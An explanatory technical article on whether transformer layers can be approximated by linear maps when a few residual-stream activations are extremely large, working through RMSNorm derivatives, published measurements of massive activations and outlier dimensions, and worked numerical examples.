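# Testing local linear models of transformer layers when a few activations are very large

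## Transformer layers and their linear approximations

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each one, and passes those vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer is a nonlinear function with hundreds of millions of parameters in a model of ordinary size. Nobody can tell by inspection how a change in the input to such a function affects its output, so researchers often approximate the layer near a particular input with a linear map, or matrix. Matrices are easy to work with because they have eigenvalues, their products are also matrices, and the effect of two changes together is the sum of their separate effects.

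A linear approximation of a transformer layer is accurate only near the chosen input. In trained language models, "near" is hard to define because a few numbers in the vectors are thousands of times larger than the rest. A test of linearity can give good or bad results depending on how the tester treats these large numbers.

### What a layer computes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector that the model keeps for each token the residual stream. Its dimension, d, is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer adds to this vector, so at any depth the residual stream is the token's initial embedding plus everything that the earlier layers have added.

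Each layer adds to the stream twice, once from an attention block and once from a feed-forward block. With h for the stream as it enters the layer and h′ for the stream as it leaves:

a = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h′ = a + FFN(Norm(a))

The bare h and a on the right-hand side are the skip connection, the path that carries the stream past a block unchanged. Norm is a normalization layer, which rescales the vector before the block receives it.

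Attention is the only place where one token's vector affects another's. The block multiplies each normalized vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of a token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, and converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total). The weighted sum of the values, after one more matrix, goes into the stream. The feed-forward block handles each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the version in the Llama models:

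FFN(x) = W₃ (SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x)

Here W₁ and W₂ map the normalized vector x to two longer vectors, SiLU is the smooth function z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and W₃ maps the result back to d numbers. A layer's nonlinearity comes from the attention weights, SiLU and the product that follows it, and normalization, while the skip connection is exactly linear.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines a layer's contribution, c(h), as the total that its two blocks add to h, so that h′ = h + c(h). A change in h reaches the feed-forward block both directly and through what attention adds. If h changes by δ, the output changes by δ plus the block response, c(h + δ) − c(h). A test of linearity is informative only about the block response, because δ reaches the output whatever the blocks do.

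### Normalization

The original transformer of 2017 normalized the stream after each addition. Most current models instead normalize the input of each block, as in the formulas above. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) calls this "pre-norm" arrangement standard and attributes the switch to exploding gradients, which made the older arrangement unstable to train. Some model families, such as Gemma 2, also normalize each block's output, so testing them requires adjusted formulas.

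Two kinds of normalization are in wide use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed the first, LayerNorm, to make training faster. It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + bᵢ, where μ = (1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ and σ² = (1/d) Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)²

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean did little of the useful work. They dropped it, got comparable accuracy, and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent depending on the model. Their RMSNorm divides by the root-mean-square size alone:

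RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / √((1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ² + ε)

The gain g and the bias b are learned. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich's formula omits it, but *LEMON* (2023) includes it in its definitions of both kinds of normalization.

For the vector (2, 4, 4, 6), with gain 1, bias 0 and ε left out, the root-mean-square is √18, about 4.24, so RMSNorm returns roughly (0.47, 0.94, 0.94, 1.41). LayerNorm returns (−1.41, 0, 0, 1.41). Multiplying the input by ten changes neither output. More generally, the output of RMSNorm before the gain always has length √d, and after the gain it lies on an ellipsoid that depends only on the gain, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. A block therefore receives the direction of the residual stream but almost no information about its length.

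Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their analysis because one can merge it into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". This is algebraically correct, but the variable scaling is a problem when testing linearity, because normalization divides every entry by the same number, which depends on the input. When one entry is much larger than the others, it nearly determines that number.

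### The Jacobian and the error it leaves

Write F(h) for the whole layer, so that F(h) = h′. The Jacobian J at a point h is the matrix of first derivatives there:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂Fᵢ / ∂hⱼ

Column j holds the rates at which all the outputs change as input entry j changes. If the vectors of all other tokens are held fixed, a common simplification, the matrix has about 16.8 million entries for d = 4,096. Because of the skip connection, J is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the contribution c. The identity's share can be large. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, subtracted the identity from the Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the ratio of the remainder's size to the full Jacobian's size fell with depth from 0.963 to 0.518.

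The first-order Taylor expansion splits the layer's output after a perturbation δ into three terms:

F(h + δ) = F(h) + Jδ + r(δ)

The local linear model rests on the assumption that the remainder r(δ) is small enough to ignore. For output entry k, the remainder is ½ δᵀHₖδ plus terms of third order and above, where Hₖ is the entry's matrix of second derivatives (its Hessian). Doubling δ doubles the linear term and quadruples the leading error, so the error as a fraction of the prediction roughly doubles.

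The exponential function, which is part of softmax, shows this in one variable. At x = 0 its value and slope are both 1, so the linear model predicts that a step δ changes the output by δ.

| Step δ | True change | Predicted change | Error | Error ÷ δ² | Error ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1052 | 0.1 | 0.0052 | 0.52 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.2214 | 0.2 | 0.0214 | 0.54 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.4918 | 0.4 | 0.0918 | 0.57 | 23% |
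| 0.8 | 1.2255 | 0.8 | 0.4255 | 0.66 | 53% |

The fifth column starts near ½, which is half the second derivative, and rises as the cubic term begins to matter. If a tester tolerates an error of 10 per cent of the prediction, the exponential departs from its linear model at a step of about 0.19, which is its departure scale for that tolerance. At a step of 0.001 the error is 0.05 per cent, so the exponential looks like a straight line.

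Like any smooth function, a transformer layer is approximately linear over a small enough step. Calling a layer "locally linear" is therefore informative only if the perturbation scale and its unit are stated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) similarly argues that methods that divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs involve a choice of which neighbourhood counts as local, and that papers should report this choice.

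### Why researchers linearize layers

One reason to use a linear approximation is to predict what editing an activation would do without performing the edit. Attribution patching does this by multiplying the gradient of an output score by the proposed edit. *AtP* (2024) reports that this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the model's components together. Another reason is steering, which means pushing activations towards a desired behaviour while the model runs. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, replace each layer with its Jacobian at a reference activation and compute the pushes from those matrices. Fernando and Guitchounts treat the residual stream as the state of a dynamical system and depth as time, and use each layer's Jacobian as the local description of one step.

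These uses depend on the Taylor expansion to different degrees. Studying how an infinitesimal disturbance grows or shrinks with depth requires only the derivative, with no remainder. An edit or a steering push has a finite size, set by the two prompts or the desired behaviour, so its expansion includes a remainder.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined that remainder for edits to single components, using one output score instead of a whole vector. Their reliability score is the absolute size of the quadratic term divided by that of the linear estimate. A value well below 1 indicates that the estimate is sound, while a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The reliability score leaves out the cubic and higher terms, for which they derived a bound that grows with the cube of the edit's length. When they estimated the bound's constant from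 three points along the path of the edit, the bound held for 82 per cent of the cases they tried in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

They also tried a correction that needed less computation because it used only the curvature of the edited neuron's own activation function. The error exceeded 750 per cent, worse than with no correction, because most of the curvature that mattered came from the rest of the network. A prediction that runs through twenty further layers can therefore fail even when the layer itself passes a test of linearity.

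### Two meanings of "sensitive"

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that many models contain a few very large activations that barely vary from input to input. Setting these activations to zero ruins the model's performance, but setting them to their averages does no harm. They introduced the term "massive activation" for a single value, at one token and one dimension, that is around a thousand or more times the median magnitude.

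A few very large activations make it unclear what counts as a small perturbation and what it means for a layer to be sensitive to an input. For example, if a vector has 4,095 entries of size 1 and one of size 10,000, a perturbation of 1% of the vector's length has length about 100, while all the entries of size 1 together have length about 64.

An input's influence on the output can mean its derivative, which is how much the output moves per unit of a tiny change, or the effect of a large change, such as deleting the input altogether. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) distinguish these as local and global attribution in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Their example is an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivative is almost ten times larger for the second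 investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, cancelling the first reduces the final capital by 105,000, while cancelling the second reduces it by only 10,000.

In that example, multiplying the derivative by the size of the change gives the right answer because the model is linear, but this doesn't work on a curve that flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2, the point used in *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), the slope is zero, but setting x to zero changes the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, and *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) treats it as a central obstacle to understanding nonlinear networks.

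The smooth curve s(x) = x / √(1 + x²) is closer to the present subject because, up to a factor of √2, it is what RMSNorm does to the first entry of the vector (x, 1). At x = 10 its value is 0.995 and its slope is just under 0.001. The linear model at that point predicts that setting x to zero will lower the output by about 0.01, but the true drop is 0.995, about a hundred times as much. A linear model can also predict too large a change. The function 0.01 sin(100x) has a slope of 1 at x = 0, but its value always stays within 0.01 of zero.

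The experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues does not establish that massive activations sit on the flat part of such a curve. Setting these activations to their average does nothing, while setting them to zero is ruinous. A flat region would explain this pattern, but so would a straight line. The activations barely vary, so replacing them with their average is a small change, and a small enough change along a straight line also does little harm. Telling the two apart requires computing the derivative and comparing its prediction with the effect of changes of several sizes.

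## Finding the very large values and what depends on them

A tester has to know which entries of the residual stream are very large, and at which tokens and layers, before choosing a point at which to compute the Jacobian or a unit for the perturbation. To find these entries, the tester runs forward passes over a sample of texts and records the stream after every layer.

### Where the values are

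Sun, Chen and colleagues require a massive activation to have a magnitude above 100 and to be at least around 1,000 times the median of the hidden state, which is the set of all the tokens' vectors at one depth. In LLaMA2-7B they found values of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 against a median of 0.2, among roughly 40,000 entries. The next largest value, 157, was nearly 800 times the median, but they count at most four massive activations in this model, so the criterion is somewhat loose.

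Massive activations occur in regular locations. Across 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, those in LLaMA2-7B were always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or newline. A text with no period or newline had only two, both at the first token. In LLaMA2-13B, they were in dimensions 2100 and 4743 and only at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also had them at punctuation and at words that carry little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

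Sun, Canziani and colleagues call a token that carries these values a spike token. When they put vocabulary items at the start of the sequence in seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent became spike tokens. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. The same items rarely became spike tokens at later positions, so being first matters far more than what the token is.

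Small changes in setup can still move the very large values. When Sun, Chen and colleagues added a start-of-sequence token, the values stayed in the same locations in both LLaMA2 models, but some of Mixtral's moved to the new token. Instruction tuning didn't change most locations, but it removed the values from Mixtral's newline token. A tester should therefore locate the values in the exact checkpoint and prompt format that the test will use.

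### Setting the values to zero and to their means

The best-known evidence about what these values do comes from two interventions by Sun, Chen and colleagues. In each, they overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where these first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the rest of the model run as usual. The table below shows perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token on WikiText (lower is better), and average accuracy over five multiple-choice tests.

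| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

With at most four very large activations set to zero, LLaMA2-7B averaged no better than guessing across the five tests. Guessing would score about 40 per cent, because three of the tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop.

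Zero is far from the values these entries take, so the effect of setting them to zero doesn't show that the model is extremely sensitive to them or that no linear approximation could hold around them. Sun, Chen and colleagues also measured how much each entry varies over 100 sequences. Dividing an entry's mean by its standard deviation gives the mean's distance from zero in standard deviations.

| Entry | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance of zero from the mean, in standard deviations |
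|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, largest | 2,556.8 | 141.0 | 18 |
| LLaMA2-7B, second largest | −1,507.0 | 83.0 | 18 |
| LLaMA2-7B, median-sized | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B, largest | −1,277.5 | 14.6 | 88 |
| LLaMA2-13B, second largest | −787.8 | 8.0 | 98 |
| LLaMA2-13B, median-sized | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Setting the largest entry to zero moves it 18 standard deviations in the smaller model and about 88 in the larger one. A local linear model need not be accurate at that distance, so the collapse alone does not refute it. The collapse also does not show that the linear model fails there, because perplexity is measured at the network's output, some thirty layers later in LLaMA2-7B, and the experiment did not compare the next layer's response with what its Jacobian predicts.

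The control has a similar weakness. Zeroing a median-sized entry moves it by less than one standard deviation, so the experiment compares a change that is common in the model's normal activations with one that never occurs there. A fairer control would move ordinary entries by 18 of their own standard deviations.

Setting the entries to their means is the intervention that keeps them within the range seen in the data. It typically shifts the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B by about 141, which is 5.5 per cent of that entry's size but 700 times the median entry. Performance stays the same, which is some evidence that the output changes very little per unit of change in this entry, at least within its normal range.

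The second largest entry in LLaMA2-7B also varies by 5.5 per cent of its mean. This fits the finding by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that the large entries of a spike token keep almost fixed ratios to one another, which means they mostly grow or shrink together. A perturbation that changes one of them and holds the others fixed therefore moves outside the range of observed activations sooner than its size in standard deviations suggests.

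There is little evidence about what happens between 1 and 18 standard deviations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reduced the size of the massive activations and found that certain tokens generally drew less attention as the values shrank, though not very predictably. This looks more like a gradual response than an abrupt one, but it does not test linearity.

### What depends on the values

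Deleting the massive activations probably does much of its damage by changing attention. Once these activations have appeared in LLaMA2-7B, later tokens attend mostly to the two spike tokens, whatever those two tokens mean. Tokens that draw attention in this way are called attention sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sinks add nearly the same values to every later token's vector, and that these values are very similar from text to text. They therefore describe massive activations as biases, meaning constants that the model adds to its computation. This is possible because normalization turns the spike tokens' vectors into almost the same input each time. Deleting the activations at layer 2 changes attention in most of the layers that follow, so the resulting perplexity is a poor guide to how any one layer behaves.

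Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, ran a similar deletion on six hybrid models. In these models, most layers use linear attention, which needs less computation because it keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, and the rest use the full attention of an ordinary transformer. Su and colleagues zeroed the four largest entries of the first token's vector at the input to every full-attention layer. Average accuracy over ten tasks fell from 51.63 to 29.43 per cent, and perplexity rose from 11.6 to 20.1. This damage is severe, but much less severe than the collapse in LLaMA2. The loss varied a lot by task, from 5 per cent of the original score on a test of physical common sense to 88 per cent on a test of finding an item hidden in a long text.

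In two of these models they tried replacing the entries with a "channel mean" instead of zero, and retrieval accuracy still fell. The LLaMA2 experiment used a different mean, which would explain the apparent conflict between the results. Sun, Chen and colleagues used the average of the massive activation itself, whereas the channel mean suppressed the spike, so it must have been far below the spike's usual value. A substituted mean therefore needs to be averaged over inputs at the same kind of token and the same dimension, because substituting an average over all the tokens in a dimension is close to deleting the activation.

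Researchers disagree about whether transformers have to develop such values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing the architecture before training, with no loss in language modelling performance. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, gave small models a separate, protected channel for the final answer, on the theory that the large values make up for the lack of one. The models still developed a smaller outlier in the new channel, concentrated on the start token. This dispute matters little when testing an existing model, because its weights already rely on the values.

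### Rise, plateau and fall

In an ordinary transformer, the very large values are absent at first, appear suddenly, stay almost constant through the middle of the network and vanish near the end. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced this pattern to a few blocks. They number attention and feed-forward blocks in a single sequence, so layer n consists of attention block 2n − 1 and feed-forward block 2n.

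| Model | Blocks in total | Blocks that create the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Block 4 of Llama 2 7B is the feed-forward block of layer 2, which matches where Sun, Chen and colleagues first saw the very large values. Every creating block in the table is a feed-forward block that acts as a roughly quadratic amplifier of one input direction. The cancelling blocks write values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B the cancelling block is the last one, so a tester who looks only at the stream after the final layer could miss the large values.

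The skip connection carries the very large values through the middle layers, between the layers that create them and those that cancel them. The blocks in these middle layers typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected dimensions than is already there, so the large values pass through each layer almost unchanged. This is another reason to test only the block response.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same sudden start in several model families. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's values jump by a factor of several hundred at layer 7. Its vector then keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, and the direction is also nearly the same across inputs. A fixed input embedding cannot explain this similarity across inputs, because Qwen3-4B has no dedicated start token.

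This profile varies between models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a jump and a plateau in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS but a smoother build-up in Gemma and Qwen3.5, often with the peak in the later layers. In hybrid models, Su and colleagues found a spike just before each full-attention layer. When they trained models with the full-attention layer at different depths, the spike moved with it.

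How far the values fall between spikes depends on how common full attention is. In one hybrid design with 1.3 billion parameters, values in the layers between two spikes averaged 18 per cent of the weaker spike's height when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78 per cent when one in three did. Each layer of a hybrid needs its own measurement, whereas one middle layer of an ordinary transformer is a reasonable guide to its neighbours. The token with the largest value also changes more often from layer to layer in a hybrid, so Su and colleagues followed the token that received the most attention instead.

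### Outlier dimensions

Researchers knew about a related kind of large value before the term "massive activation" was in use. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older transformer that learns to fill in masked words, and several related models. Each layer of BERT ends in a LayerNorm. The researchers looked for dimensions where the LayerNorm's gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from their average in at least half of the layers. They found two in BERT-base, 308 and 381.

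Setting the gain and bias of those two dimensions to zero throughout the model changed only 48 of its 110 million parameters but raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random dimensions left it at 2.31. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated the effect in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, where accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent. They pointed out that zeroing a dimension's gain and bias zeroes that entry of the layer's output, so these experiments are also deletions. Without knowing the natural spread of the entries, we again can't tell how far outside the data the model was pushed.

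Unlike massive activations, outlier dimensions are unusually large at most tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values in them for up to 95 per cent of tokens. Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of these values correlates with how often the token occurs in the training data. Leaving out the spike tokens therefore removes massive activations from a test, but not outlier dimensions.

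Whether massive activations occur in outlier dimensions depends partly on how outlier dimensions are defined. Sun, Chen and colleagues searched LLaMA2 using a definition from earlier work on model compression, which requires magnitudes above 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and 6 per cent of the tokens. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none held massive activations. But they also note that dimension 2100 of LLaMA2-13B, which does hold massive activations, has an outlying normalization weight, much like those Kovaleva and colleagues had looked for.

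In Qwen3-235B, massive activations and outlier dimensions overlap. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found values above 1,000 at the first token in dimensions 1806 and 1423. Dimension 1423 is also large at most other tokens, and they call such a dimension a residual sink. Masking it at every token would remove both a massive activation and an outlier dimension, so the result would not separate their effects. A mask should therefore specify both the token and the dimension.

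### Which recent models have massive activations

Qiu and colleagues found massive activations in two of the four recent models they examined, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. They found none in Qwen3-Next, whose largest value is 38.5, and attribute this to a gate that lets the model scale attention's output directly. They also report none in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, where each attention head has a learned "sink" score that can absorb attention in place of a real token.

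The verdict on GPT-OSS does not hold up well, because Chen and colleagues measured a value of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b, about 7,200 times the median entry of the same token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* offers a possible reason. The learned score can absorb attention, but it has no value vector and so cannot supply a constant. The model may still need massive activations at its start token to do that. Qiu and colleagues write about the hidden states of "real tokens", so they may have excluded the start token, or they may have used the larger GPT-OSS model. They also averaged over layers in their plots, but this alone would not hide a value of 43,008, which would still add more than 1,000 to an average over two dozen layers. For the 20B model, Chen and colleagues' direct measurement is the better evidence.

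Chen and colleagues' census is the broadest so far, covering 24 checkpoints from eight families. They count 20 as having massive activations, but two of these, gemma-2-2b and Qwen3.5-27B, are doubtful because their printed peaks and medians give ratios of only about 59 and 742. They also compare each value with the median of its own token's vector, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues used the median over all tokens, and this choice can change whether a model qualifies. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a value of 7,968 but doesn't qualify because the median at that token is 13.9. It might well qualify against the lower median of ordinary tokens.

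The clearest newer cases of small values are in the Qwen3.5 family, which also gates its full attention. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models fail because their values are too small, with peaks of 122, 132 and 956. By comparison, Gemma3-27B-it reaches 696,320. Gating seems to shrink the values without always removing them. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest entry was 17,536 in a model without a gate and 378 in one with a gate. Su and colleagues still found peaks before the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5.

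A model that falls below the threshold can still have a few entries that dominate its vectors. Qiu and colleagues found outlier dimensions in all four of their models, including Qwen3-Next, where dimension 1572 is consistently the largest across tokens.

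## How normalization ties every value to the largest ones

The largest entries nearly determine the number that normalization divides by, so a change in a massive activation changes every other entry that the block receives at that token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, a spike token's normalized vector has two large entries, and its ordinary entries are close to zero. Whether a linear model captures such changes depends on the derivative of the normalization layer, which has a simple formula.

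### The derivative of RMSNorm

With the gain and ε left out, RMSNorm multiplies h by √d/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h:

yᵢ = √d hᵢ / ‖h‖

Increasing hⱼ raises the numerator if i and j are the same entry. It also changes the length in the denominator, at the rate hⱼ/‖h‖. The quotient rule combines the two:

∂yᵢ/∂hⱼ = (√d/‖h‖)(Iᵢⱼ − hᵢhⱼ/‖h‖²)

Here Iᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Writing ĥ for h divided by its length, the whole Jacobian is:

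J = (√d/‖h‖)(I − ĥĥᵀ)

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) uses the same formula to study how small disturbances grow inside language models. The bracket removes the part of a perturbation that points along h. The factor in front, 1 divided by the root-mean-square of h, rescales the rest. The learned gain then multiplies row i by gᵢ. A nonzero ε lets through a little of the change along h, but this is negligible for a vector as long as a spike token's.

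Sun, Chen and colleagues measured massive activations averaging 2,557 and −1,507 in LLaMA2-7B, where d = 4,096. If the ordinary part of a spike token with these two values has a mean of zero and a root-mean-square of 0.5, then the ordinary part has length 32, and the whole vector has length 2,968 and a root-mean-square of 46.4. The mean and root-mean-square of the ordinary part are assumed, but they are consistent with their finding that the median magnitude over all tokens is 0.2 and that about a tenth of entries exceed 0.6.

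A perturbation along h has no first-order effect on the output, because the bracket removes it. Larger perturbations along h also have no effect unless they reverse the sign of h, because RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of h. At the spike token, RMSNorm divides a perturbation perpendicular to h by 46.4. At a token with the same ordinary part and no massive activations, it would divide the same perturbation by 0.5, which doubles it. The perturbation that reaches the block is therefore about 93 times smaller at the spike token.

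Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, prove that, with the gain included, RMSNorm can stretch a perturbation by at most the largest gain divided by the root-mean-square of the input. They also measured the shrinkage in two Llama-style models they trained, with 0.1 billion and 1 billion parameters. In training, gradients flow backwards through the transpose of the same Jacobian, so comparing a gradient's length before and after this step shows how much RMSNorm shrinks it. The longer a token's vector was, the more its gradient shrank, and the first token's gradient shrank the most.

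The shrinkage also makes RMSNorm look very linear at a spike token. For a perpendicular perturbation whose length is x times ‖h‖, the linear model's error as a fraction of its prediction is (√(1 + x²) − 1)/x, or roughly x/2. This error reaches 10 per cent when x is about 0.2. In the example, that takes a perturbation of length 6.5 at the token without massive activations and 600 at the spike token, where 600 is nearly 19 times the length of the whole ordinary part. A tester who adds the same noise to both tokens will find normalization far more linear at the spike token, mainly because the noise is tiny compared with the vector.

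### Shrinking the massive activations

Changing the massive activations themselves gives a very different result. Suppose that a tester shrinks both by the same fraction t and leaves the ordinary part alone. This resembles their natural variation, since the large entries of a spike token keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. Let M² be the sum of the squares of the massive activations (8.81 million in the example) and U² the sum of the squares of the other entries (about 1,024). After normalization, the ordinary part grows by the factor

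G(t) = √[(M² + U²) / ((1 − t)²M² + U²)]

while the linear model predicts a factor of almost exactly 1 + t. One standard deviation of either massive activation is 5.5 per cent of its mean, so the first row of the table is a typical natural variation and the last row is deletion.

| Fraction t removed | In standard deviations | True growth of the ordinary part | Linear prediction | Error ÷ predicted change |
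|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 1 | 1.058 | 1.055 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.111 | 1.100 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.99 | 18 | 68 | 1.99 | 67 |
| 1 | 18 | 93 | 2.0 | 91 |

The linear model is accurate over the natural range but useless for predicting the effect of deletion. As long as the massive activations dominate the length, G(t) is approximately 1/(1 − t), which starts with a slope of 1 and then climbs steeply. With a tolerance of 10 per cent of the predicted change, the departure scale is t = 0.09, or a little over one and a half standard deviations. At deletion, G(t) reaches 93, and it stays finite only because the ordinary part has a length of its own. The linear model predicts at most a doubling, however large the massive activations are.

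This explains at least part of why setting these values to their means has a different effect from setting them to zero. Setting them to their means is usually a change of the size shown in the first row.

The last rows depend on the assumed root-mean-square of the ordinary part, but the first ones hardly do. If it were 1 instead of 0.5, deletion would multiply the ordinary part by 46, and if it were 0.25, by 186. If the spike token also had the value of 157 that Sun, Chen and colleagues don't count as massive, the vector would stay longer after the deletion, and the ordinary part would grow only by a factor of about 19. The linear model would predict a doubling in all these cases, so a tester can see that it fails without knowing the ordinary part precisely.

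Deleting only one of the massive activations changes the ordinary part much less, because the other keeps the length large. Without the value of 2,557, the ordinary part grows by a factor of 1.97, while the linear model predicts 1.74. Without the value of −1,507, it grows by a factor of 1.16, while the linear model predicts 1.26. Deleting both multiplies the ordinary part by 93, far more than the sum of the separate effects. An experiment that deletes one entry at a time can therefore badly underestimate the entries' combined effect.

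Increasing the massive activations changes the normalized ordinary part less than decreasing them does. Doubling both massive activations halves the normalized ordinary part, but the linear model predicts that it becomes zero. Tripling them reduces it to a third, but the linear model predicts that every ordinary entry changes sign.

A large relative error in the ordinary part can be a small error in the block's input. Before any shrinking, the normalized ordinary part has length 0.69 in a vector of length 64, so doubling it at t = 0.5 turns the whole vector by less than one degree. The largest entry also barely changes at first, going from 55.13 after normalization to 55.12 at t = 0.5 and 54.8 at t = 0.9, but it then drops to 37.5 at t = 0.99 and to zero at t = 1. The linear model predicts 55.13 throughout. The actual values follow the same curve as x/√(1 + x²), which is nearly flat for large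 x, so a massive activation is on a saturated part of the normalization function.

The weights that come next, including the learned gain, determine which of these numbers matters more. A block that relies on the two large entries receives almost the same input until the tester has reduced them by more than nine tenths. A block that does not use those entries responds to the ordinary part of the input, which has already doubled at t = 0.5.

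### Outliers as a way of rescaling

Qiu and colleagues argue that models use outliers to scale down all the other entries, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. On their account, an outlier increases the number that RMSNorm divides by, while its own value contributes little to the block.

RMSNorm alone can't shrink the whole vector, because its output before the gain always has length √d. A larger outlier only takes up a larger share of that length. The model then has to scale the outlier down, and the learned gains appear to do this. Qiu and colleagues report gains of about 0.006 in outlier dimensions, against an average of about 1. In a hybrid model with 24.6 billion parameters, dimension 304 was large at nearly every token. Its gain was unlike the others in every layer and fell as low as 0.004.

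They also derive a bound that shows how the two steps combine. Let r be the outlier's share of the vector's length, |hₖ|/‖h‖, and let η be the outlier's gain divided by the largest gain. The root-mean-square of RMSNorm's output is then at most

(largest gain) × √(1 − r² + η²r²)

If the outlier makes up 0.9 of the length and η is 0.006, the square root is 0.44, so the outlier cuts the output's maximum strength by more than half. At 0.99 of the length, the square root is 0.14. In both cases, almost all of the remaining strength comes from the ordinary entries.

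The small gains fit this account well but don't prove it, because a dimension that had become large for an unrelated reason would also need a small gain to keep it from dominating the block's input. Qiu and colleagues provide stronger support. They trained models with the outliers clipped or the normalization removed, and most of these models learned less well or failed to train. These experiments don't explain why a network needs to rescale its vectors.

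Chen, Lin and Yao instead explain massive activations as a protection against oversized gradients that the model learns during training. When many later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients flow back to it. In six models, the typical gradient at the first token's attention input was roughly 10 to 100 times the average for the other early tokens. A massive activation would reduce the gradient that reaches the residual stream, because it lengthens the token's vector and RMSNorm divides the gradient by that vector's root-mean-square.

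Their best evidence comes from a model of 0.3 billion parameters. During training, they weakened the gradients through the sink token's value vector and left the forward computation unchanged. The massive activations shrank considerably, but the attention sinks mostly remained. This is a clean test because no change to the forward formula could have made large values less useful. However, they ran it only at that size, and they don't rule out other causes such as the optimizer or the training data.

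Both explanations may be right. Qiu and colleagues apply theirs mainly to outlier dimensions, while Chen, Lin and Yao are concerned with massive activations at the first token. Both rely on the same factor, √d/‖h‖, so the Jacobian of a trained model is the same whichever explanation is used.

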